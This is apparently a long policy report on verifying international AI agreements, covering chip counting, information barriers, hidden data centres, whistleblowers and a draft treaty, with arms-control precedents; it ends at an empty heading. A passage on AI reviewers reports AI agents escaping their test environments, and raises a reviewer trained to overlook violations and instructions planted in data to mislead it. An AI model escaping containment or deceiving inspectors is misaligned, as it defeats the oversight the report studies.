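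During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly agreed on limits they could check by satellite. The main exception was the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

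The two sides later found a narrower arrangement, in which a sensor at a missile plant would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. In the model's terms, the negotiators reduced leakage until a deal became possible, and accepted that some violations might go undetected.

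These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off has mattered. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always object that inspectors might spy. Politics also affects how much inspection a government considers enough. In early 1963, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that needed such inspections.

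### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

In 2023 Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe asked which technologies make the trade-off worst. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, summarises their two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. When the uses look alike, inspectors must see more before they can rule out cheating, which raises L.

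Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors checking a widely used technology will see many things the agreement does not cover, which lowers H.

Long-range missiles became easier to monitor as rocket technology developed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos and launching larger, liquid-fuelled space rockets from well-known sites. The United States could tell them apart by satellite, and the two countries agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this, but the missiles and space rockets had also become easier to distinguish.

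| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | What states have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since about 1970 | Usually | For a few tasks | Limits that satellites could check |
| Ships | Yes, for large warships | Very widely | Limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
| Nuclear technology | Often not: one plant can make material for reactors or bombs | For a few tasks | Intrusive inspections by the IAEA |
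| Biotechnology | Often not | Very widely | A ban on biological weapons in 1972, without inspectors |
| AI | Often not | Increasingly widely | No inspections |

The IAEA has an advantage that an AI body would lack. Its inspectors need close access to nuclear plants, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's armed forces.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI with biological weapons. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building that houses it may contain many trade secrets. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, then secretly ran a large weapons programme for years. Daley adds that later talks on inspections also broke down over export controls and other ordinary disputes, so the technology was not the only problem.

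### Where AI falls

AI does badly on both variables. Vaynman and Volpe put it in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian systems look nearly identical, and both are becoming part of almost everything else a modern state does. To tell whether a model served a hospital or a cyber command, an inspector would have to see its instructions, its data and the tools connected to it, which are what an intelligence agency most wants to hide.

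Daley imagines a deal in which the United States and China must each declare any training run above an agreed amount of computing. To check these declarations, monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

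Even counting the chips in a data centre can reveal secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that inspectors who enter to count chips may learn what security systems protect the site. That information is useful to anyone who wants to break in and steal a model.

A state may also gain an unusually large advantage by cheating. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that AI could greatly increase a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. If this is right, a small chance of detection will not deter either country.

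The monitoring needed may even grow during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development by two rivals. Each keeps adding computing power during the pause, so a state that secretly resumes development needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months at the start of the pause but under six after two years. The other country must therefore detect cheating sooner, and after about 19 months the pause is no longer worth the monitoring it requires.

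Halving the resources that monitoring uses extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling them rules out a deal from the start. Gan's numbers are illustrative and leave out the harm from exposed secrets. Including it would make the agreement fail sooner.

### Can narrower rules or better tools help?

Critics of this pessimism reply that an agreement does not have to cover all of AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied the lessons of nuclear verification, thinks the problem may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic and calls AI's military and civilian uses "inseparable", but it also accepts that outsiders can partly observe large-scale computing.

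This reply works well for rules about how many chips a country has and where they are, but less well for rules about what the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of "a large leap" from finding a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. Inspectors trying to make that leap would face the trade-off again.

The wording of a rule can also make compliance impossible to check, however much access inspectors have. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) excludes promises that concern only intentions, because no observable fact could show that a state had broken them. A promise not to develop AI "for military purposes" is close to being one of these, whereas breaking a promise not to train any model above a stated size would leave evidence in chips, electricity use and records.

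*The Manhattan Trap* applies the two variables to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It accepts that controls on AI in general will probably fail. But a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. States could limit leaks by keeping the computers that train such models away from those that run military models.

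The paper also argues that imperfect verification would be enough. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. But this result depends on leaders believing that winning the race would bring them almost nothing. If they value winning alone at 12 instead of 2, they will race even if they are sure their rival won't.

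Size is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Daley points out that more efficient training can produce a dangerous model below the agreed limit. A finished model can gain abilities when users give it more computing power for each problem.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree to require distinct hardware, watermarks or safety procedures for military systems. Companies might join to keep their access to government contracts. This could work for drones, which other countries eventually see. It is less likely to work for intelligence agencies, which would gain little by marking a model they want to keep hidden.

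Other researchers want to detect violations without leaking secrets, much as the sensor did for the INF Treaty. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes methods that let two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. This would be like lowering the 0.8 in the example. Harack concedes that the commercial version of this technology might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

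Better technology can also make a deal harder to reach. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, distinguishes tools by how they affect the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing secrets. A better satellite helps because it lets a state check more without anyone's permission. A tool inside a data centre helps only if the centre's owner can confirm what it collects. Daley adds that AI can find patterns in harmless-looking records, and that a state must worry about what future systems will find in the records it hands over today. The state may therefore release less, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access.

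### What this means for a body that needs consent

An international body, unlike a rival state, can inspect a country and tell the other side only whether it has complied. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would avoid the trade-off in principle. In practice, the inspected state must trust the body to keep its secrets, and its rival must trust the body to report cheating. Iraq stopped trusting UNSCOM to keep its secrets after American intelligence used UNSCOM to eavesdrop.

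Institutional independence therefore affects how much a body can find out. If no member controls the staff or equipment, states have less reason to fear leaks and can safely allow more inspection. A body that appears to be controlled by one government will get less access, even from states that comply.

States may agree to inspections too weak to deter cheating, which is more dangerous than refusing inspections altogether. In the original example, B would accept a detection rate of 18.75%. At that rate it could expect to gain 2.5 by cheating, so it might sign the agreement, admit the inspectors and cheat anyway. A body that can get only such terms should decline to certify compliance and publish an estimate of how large a violation it could miss.

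Limited access can still be useful. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that Iran would probably have rejected a deal that opened those bases, since inspections there could have helped the United States choose targets. Partial monitoring was worth having because a bomb needs nuclear material as well as explosives, and inspectors were watching the plants that could produce that material.

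The large data centres that train frontier models are the obvious candidate for a similar bottleneck in AI. The rules could require states to keep classified work out of any building that inspectors may enter. That would be expensive for the United States, whose intelligence agencies rely on commercial cloud companies. The agencies would have to pay for separate sites or accept foreign inspectors close to their computers.

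## How inspectors could check secret sites and find undeclared ones

Inspectors could already count the AI chips at any site they were allowed to enter. After a few years of technical development, they could probably also check whether anyone had trained a banned model there, without seeing the model itself. They would have a fair chance of finding a hidden site with ten thousand chips or more, but almost no chance of noticing an intelligence agency using a permitted model for a secret purpose.

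### How chemical and nuclear inspectors handle secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, including a military base. The inspected state must let the team into the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, but the two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. This is managed access. Under the convention's inspection rules, the state may:

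- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether chemicals on the convention's lists are present
- let the inspectors choose some of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to certain areas.

A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

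Choosing buildings at random can work well even when inspectors may enter only a few of them. Suppose a base has 50 buildings and the inspectors may pick ten at random. If the state is hiding something in one building, they have a 20% chance of picking it. If the hidden work takes up five buildings, they have a 69% chance of picking at least one.

Some of these rules would suit AI badly. Covering a site's computers hides little that chemical inspectors need, but it would hide what AI inspectors came to examine. A technician can also delete a model in minutes, without leaving the residues that chemicals do. Managed access is therefore better for finding chips, which are hard to move out of a watched building, than for finding models. Challenge inspections also have little track record, because no member is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. Inspectors have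 practised them only in exercises.

Covering things up does not help when the secret object is the one that inspectors need to check. Radiation from a nuclear warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement would also reveal details of its design. An information barrier is a device that measures the object and shows only whether it passed an agreed test. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one for plutonium from dismantled weapons:

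1. The host puts a closed container next to a radiation detector, inside a shielded enclosure.
2. A computer works out whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is of weapons grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount.
3. The inspector sees a green or red light for each question, and nothing else.

The host fears that the device stores or transmits the measurements, and the inspector fears that somebody has rigged it to show green. Engineers can reduce both fears by using simple parts and building several copies, so that each side can pick some at random to take apart. The three partners demonstrated prototypes but never used the system for routine inspections.

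For an AI version, both sides would have to agree on an exact question, such as whether a training run exceeded a certain size. They would also need hardware simple enough for both to check. Modern AI chips are hard to check because they have tens of billions of transistors.

### Which methods could work inside a classified facility?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts the main verification options into six layers. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle expose a violation without the others. But a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point, so inspectors have to be about equally sure that its declarations are true, that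 the declared work follows the rules, that no other large-scale work happens at known sites, and that no large hidden sites exist.

The table covers the technical methods for checking sites that a state has declared. Its last column is a judgement, not a test result.

| Method | What it can prove | What it may leak | How ready it is | Could it work in a classified facility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
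| Counting chips | How many chips are there, and whether any have left | The site's layout, security and capacity | Ready, but slow and labour-intensive | Yes, with managed access, unless the number of chips is itself secret |
| Limiting the links between groups of chips | That the groups can't efficiently join in one large training run | The network's layout | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Yes; it is probably the best candidate |
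| Re-running samples of the work | That declared computations took place as described | The model and data, unless the re-run is well protected | Needs shared secure computers that don't exist yet | Unlikely, because secret data might have to leave the building |
| Recorders and sensors | Whether declared work explains what the chips did | Data traffic and work patterns; the devices could also hide spying equipment | Needs development and hostile testing | Only if the agency accepts devices that foreigners have checked |
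| Security features in chips | Which program, model and data a chip used | Little if they work, a great deal if someone breaks them | Commercial versions exist | Not yet, because a major state might defeat them |
| AI reviewers | Whether a model, its data and its code pass agreed tests | A little with each verdict | Experimental | Perhaps, on an isolated computer that the agency guards |

### Counting chips and limiting their connections

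Inspectors can begin with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think governments could immediately start sending inspectors to count a data centre's chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

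An inspector may not have to travel to the site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It calls this method relatively established but relatively invasive. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to welcome a live camera.

Chips' response times could also help inspectors check where the chips are. Each chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and the delay would show the chip's maximum distance from each server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most about 1,500 kilometres away. This reveals only a rough location, which is an advantage for a secret site. But each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

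Counting chips does not show what they are doing, but limiting the connections between them can partly address this without anyone reading a model. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model that answers written questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment without needing to see any code.

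Each group of chips has to be too small to break the rule on its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. By the paper's figures, 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that limit in about three months without any outside link. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the check further, so the draft treaty would restrict research on them.

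### Checking a computation without reading it

To find out what a data centre actually computed, inspectors can re-run small samples of its work:

1. The operator keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model at different stages.
2. It gives the inspectors a "cryptographic commitment" to each file. This is a short string of characters that identifies the file without revealing its contents, so any later change to the file would show.
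3. The inspectors choose some stages of the run at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats those stages and compares the results with the record.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the results match.

If 5% of the stages in a record were false, inspectors who checked 50 stages would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one false one. A cheat might instead invent results that pass the comparison, so inspectors would also need to test for forged data and code.

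The two sides must also agree on where to put the trusted computer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. The inspected state would send its encrypted files there, and the inspectors would send their tests. Neither side could read what the other had sent. The tests must be hidden because a state that knew them could prepare a model to pass them. This arrangement could work well for a commercial model. It would be a lot to ask of an intelligence agency, which would have to send secret files to a building it shares with a rival.

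Even a perfect record covers only the work that the operator declares, so inspectors must also check whether the declared jobs account for all the time the chips spent working. Sensors can estimate that time from power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, but not exactly. If 5% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s is unexplained, that work equals the output of 5,000 chips, which is enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit in under three days. Sensors are therefore better suited to enforcing rules about very large training runs than rules with stricter limits.

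Recorders on the data cables could be more precise, but the most thorough version would have to capture everything that passes between individual chips, which would mean redesigning the equipment around them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler option of recording at the link between a data centre and the outside world. This would provide raw evidence for later checks, but it does not address undeclared computers. At a classified site, the external link may also carry the agency's most sensitive traffic. Agencies have reason to fear that a recorder there could be used to spy on them, because American intelligence hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera system.

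Researchers disagree about how soon such devices could be ready. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months of concentrated work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists unsolved problems in nearly every part of the design, and predicts that states will be able to get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress. Both could be right, because building a recorder takes much less time than showing that a hostile state can't fool it.

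The Oxford group judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. It was much less hopeful about AI in weapons. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests that trusted verification could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of frontier AI. Both the five-year estimate and this reduction in risk depend on governments paying to develop verification before they need it.

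### Can inspectors trust the chips, or an AI reviewer?

Some AI chips already have useful security features. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software. "Confidential computing" is the commercial technology behind the private tests that Harack describes, in which each side sees only the result. He reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that this can work by inspecting each other's code and running it on private data from more than one organisation. Companies and government institutes could use the same approach for commercial models today.

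These features may not be secure enough to trust with state secrets. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had put through a demanding certification. Intel also counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which reports both examples, adds that engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. If the chips had to be replaced instead, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

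China would also have to believe that an American company had hidden nothing in its chips, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. This is hard to verify because a laboratory can examine the full structure of an advanced chip only by destroying it. Separate checking devices are more promising because they can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries could manufacture together.

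An AI reviewer would be closer to the nuclear information barrier. It could in principle read the model, data and code on an isolated computer and return only a verdict. Like a human inspector, and unlike a fixed test program, it could follow up a suspicion by designing new tests as it went along. A human inspector would remember any secrets afterwards, but the operators would erase the AI's memory.

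When *Verifying International Agreements on AI* appeared in July 2025, it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. They have become much more capable since, so trust is now probably the bigger obstacle. The country that trained the agent could have taught it to overlook certain things, and neither side could rule this out by examining the file. The inspected state could plant instructions in its data that mislead the agent. The agent might also get out of the isolated computer, as OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments in July 2026.

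Each yes-or-no verdict also reveals a little information. One answer gives far too little to copy a model, but 20 well-chosen answers can pick out one item from about a million, which might be enough to identify a target. The rules should therefore limit the number of questions as well as their subjects.

### Why keep AI data centres away from military sites?

States can make future inspections easier before they agree to any. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative advises them not to put AI facilities next to other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. Inspectors could then enter an AI data centre without passing more secret equipment. The START I treaty of 1991 set a good precedent by barring the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites.

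This advice costs little to follow before a government starts building, but a lot afterwards. Armed forces may also want to hide where their computers are so that an enemy cannot bomb the sites. The Oxford group suggests research on data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would examine a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the armed forces would then move it to a location they need not disclose.

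Separation protects secrets at civilian sites but does not give inspectors access to classified ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at those sites. They acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Limiting access might help get a treaty signed, but the body would then depend on its least mature methods at the sites where a state could most easily hide a violation.

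### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Inspectors have often needed outside help to find a hidden site. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. Iran had not declared the uranium enrichment plant there to the IAEA, whose inspectors first visited it in February 2003.

A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but hiding one quickly gets easier as its size falls, as the table shows. The times and chances of detection come from a draft by Scher and colleagues, which uses the H100 chip as its unit. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

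| H100 chips | Power for the chips | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Yes, easily |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | With difficulty |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Very unlikely from outside |

Satellites can photograph a site's buildings and power lines and measure its heat. A state could bury the power lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. It could also put the computers inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter. A state wouldn't need to disguise a site with 1,000 chips this way, because the site would use roughly as much power as a hospital.

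Progress in AI makes undeclared sites harder to find. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors who could safely ignore sites with fewer than 10,000 chips one year would have to look for sites with as few as about 1,100 two years later. More efficient chips would also shrink the buildings and power lines these sites need.

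Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for secret buildings. Many small data centres can now work together on one model, but each still needs chips, which few companies can make. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Even a classified government programme probably bought its chips from a supplier with sales records.

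The main gap is chips that have already disappeared from the records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill ten sites of 10,000 chips each. China also makes some notable AI chips of its own, which foreign inspectors could not count without access to its factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips, does not cover ordinary graphics cards, though the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the most powerful of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

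People are the other source of evidence. Papers on leading models have listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. Hiding a data centre in some places can involve still more people. A state that wanted to put one under water, for example, might need help from one of the few companies that have done it.

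A well-designed programme could make it easier for such people to speak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests rewards, anonymous reports and regular meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a state cannot simply cut its staff off from inspectors. Inspectors could also interview employees about a narrow list of agreed topics and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Both methods need little new technology. Their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Fewer people may need to know it as AI takes over more of the engineering.

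Reporting a state secret can be dangerous. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him from Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. The draft treaty would prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers and have members offer them asylum. Asylum might help people who manage to leave the country, but it would do little for someone whose passport the state already holds.

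### Why a secret use leaves almost no trace

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a permitted model on 16 chips in an existing building to look for ways into foreign networks. The chips draw about as much power as a few electric ovens, and satellite images show nothing new. The agency may already own the chips, or can buy them with an ordinary order for office equipment. The few people who know about the work have security clearances and may regard it as legitimate.

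Adapting the model leaves little more evidence. Under the draft treaty, a group of 16 H100s or fewer needs no monitoring, and a training run of fewer than 10²² operations needs no approval. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform that many operations, so an agency could spend several days training a model on classified data without breaking any rule or telling anyone.

Even complete access to the computer might not show inspectors whether a violation occurred. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that the same request to a model can be acceptable in one setting and a violation in another. For example, a hospital's security team and a foreign intruder may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software and get identical answers. To tell the two cases apart, inspectors would need to know who asked and what they did next.

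The technical layers help only if a state keeps every copy of a model inside monitored data centres. That might be possible for a new and closely guarded model, but it is already impossible for models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI system than that nobody is misusing an old one, so their treaty concentrates on training. An AI body should likewise avoid promising to detect secret uses.

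### How much do several sources add?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a body has five independent ways to learn of a hidden data centre, each with a 20% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the body has about a 67% chance of finding the site within a year.

Suppose that three of the five sources belong to the state under suspicion, such as its electricity records, its companies' chip sales records and its own office for whistleblowers. If the state controls what these reveal, inspectors can rely only on the other two, which might be foreign satellites and foreign spies. The chance of detection then falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

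| Independent sources | Found within one year | Found within two years | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| Two | 36% | 59% | 74% |

With two sources, the body would need two and a half years to reach the 67% chance of detection that five sources would give it in one year. A training run takes only a few months. The number of sources also affects whether a state tries to cheat. If a state would gain as much from cheating as it would lose from being caught, deterring it takes at least a 50% chance of detection. Five sources would therefore deter it, but two would not, because they give only a 36% chance per year.

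Real sources are rarely independent. A state that moves its chips underground hides them from satellites and probably limits the number of workers who know about them, so the two sources tend to fail together. If all five sources failed in exactly the same cases, five would be no better than one, and the chance would stay at 20%. Extra sources also add false alarms. If each one pointed to an innocent state in 5% of years, five would produce at least one false alarm in about 23% of years.

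It is therefore worth asking who controls each of a proposed body's sources of information, as well as how many it has. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) makes a useful start by distinguishing methods that need little or no access to the suspected state, such as satellites, from those that need the state's approval or special rules for chips.

### A technical body that relies on its members' spies

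The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes one such body. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Their treaty would create a technical body under an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China. The Council would pay the body's regular budget, appoint its Director-General and have the power to recall them. It would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision and neither could run the body alone.

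Information would reach the body and leave it as follows:

1. Each member declares every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, within 120 days of joining, and updates the list at least every 90 days.
2. Inspectors and monitoring equipment check the declared sites continuously.
3. Members watch each other with their own satellites, intercepts and spies, and can send the body what they find.
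4. The body passes everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, which run separate verification efforts of their own.
5. Any member may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Council has to approve it by consensus. The state then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors.

The body would have far more informational independence than any existing AI organisation, because it could count chips and monitor their use at declared sites everywhere. It would have very little for undeclared sites, where it would depend mainly on its members' intelligence services and on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues argue that giving an international body the intelligence service it would need would be unprecedented. They also expect the United States and China would insist on checking each other in any case.

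An American agency has a strong motive to expose a Chinese violation, and a Chinese agency has a strong motive to expose an American one, so the two rivals may watch each other more closely than a neutral office would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that states with weaker intelligence services could rely on this rivalry. But they would lose that protection if Washington and Beijing quietly agreed to ignore each other's classified programmes, and the other members would have no good way to find out.

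The draft treaty makes challenge inspections easier to block than the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which it is modeled. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The draft treaty requires the United States and China to both agree, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. It also requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors, and it doesn't oblige any country to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

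The rule on passing information to both powers also creates a difficulty. If Britain told the body about a hidden data centre in China, the body would have to pass the tip to China, which could then move the chips and look for the informant. The draft also requires the body to protect secrets and the identities of whistleblowers, but it does not specify which rule takes priority. Whatever other members, such as India or France, declared to the body would routinely go to American and Chinese officials. This is close to the reverse of UNMOVIC's rule in Iraq, under which information flowed only inward.

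A drafter could make the body less dependent while keeping much of this design. Inspections could go ahead unless a large majority objected, as they do for chemical weapons. The body could keep a tip secret from the state it concerns until inspectors arrive. It could also buy commercial satellite images, as the IAEA does, and run a whistleblower line without sharing names outside its office. In the invented example, two such sources would give it a 36% chance each year of finding a hidden site without relying on any member's intelligence service.

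## What happens when a powerful state refuses?

In July 2001 the United States rejected an inspection agreement for biological weapons. Six weeks later, the press revealed that the country had been running secret germ research. This refusal is the closest precedent for a powerful state refusing to let in an AI governance body, because biotechnology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses.

### The biological weapons protocol and three secret projects

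The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, circulated a full draft in March 2001. It would have required states to declare their biodefence laboratories and certain other sites, accept some randomly chosen visits, and allow investigations if another member accused them of cheating. The host state would have had considerable control over what visitors saw.

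On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the meeting in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to deter cheats and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". The other governments did not continue without the United States, and the talks collapsed the following month. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

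On 4 September 2001 the New York Times described three American projects:

| Project | Who ran it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, from 1997 | CIA | Engineers built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, without live germs |
| Bacchus, from 1999 | The Pentagon's threat reduction agency | A team bought equipment on the open market and built a small germ plant in Nevada, to see whether someone could do this unnoticed. It made only harmless bacteria |
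| Jefferson, planned in 2001 | The Pentagon's intelligence agency | Scientists would recreate a genetically altered anthrax strain first made in Russia, to test the American vaccine against it |

Members of the convention exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence work. The United States had listed none of these projects. The declarations are a political commitment that nobody checks, so the omission became public only through press reports.

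Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The sites visitors might have entered included the Ohio laboratory of Battelle, the contractor chosen to make the altered anthrax. Mahley's stated reason was therefore at least partly true, since the United States did have secrets that visits could have exposed.

The projects do not show that the United States was making weapons. The convention allows work on germs for protective purposes, and government lawyers had approved the projects. Critics said the convention bans delivery devices designed for hostile use and makes no exception for copying one. An inspector from a rival state would probably have sided with the critics, so the United States had a reason to refuse inspections whether or not it was complying.

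The United States might have refused the protocol even without Clear Vision and Bacchus. The Clinton administration ran both projects while it was still negotiating. The next administration refused the protocol, and in the same year it also rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced its withdrawal from a missile defence treaty. Drug companies had objected to the visits as well. Secrecy was one of several reasons for the refusal, and outsiders still can't tell how much it mattered.

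When a state refuses, an AI body can check what the state had declared beforehand and whether it offers an alternative. In 2001 the declarations were incomplete. The United States offered no other way to inspect suspicious sites until the review conference later that year, when it suggested measures that relied mostly on national laws and the UN Secretary-General.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

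Fifty-five years earlier, the United States had wanted inspections that no state could block. When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling atomic energy to a UN commission on 14 June 1946, he demanded swift punishment for violators, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The five permanent members of the Security Council would have given up the veto they had acquired the year before, but only for this purpose.

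Baruch himself had added the demand to limit the veto. The State Department report behind his plan relied on international ownership of dangerous plants, which would make an illegal plant easy to recognise and so give other states timely warning. Dean Acheson, who had led the work on that report, thought attacking the veto would make the plan fail. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and keeping the veto.

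On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Acheson was probably right about the tactics, but a gentler plan might still have failed. Stalin already had a large bomb programme and little reason to halt it while only the United States had bombs. Soviet delegates also complained that the majority in any new authority would side with Washington, as the UN majority did at the time.

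Baruch was right that a sanctions system with a veto cannot punish the states that hold the veto, but his plan failed because those states also had to agree to it. Unlike his plan, the draft AI treaty of November 2025 lets the United States or China block decisions. This might make it easier for them to sign but make the treaty harder to enforce against them.

### Where the powers stood in late 2026

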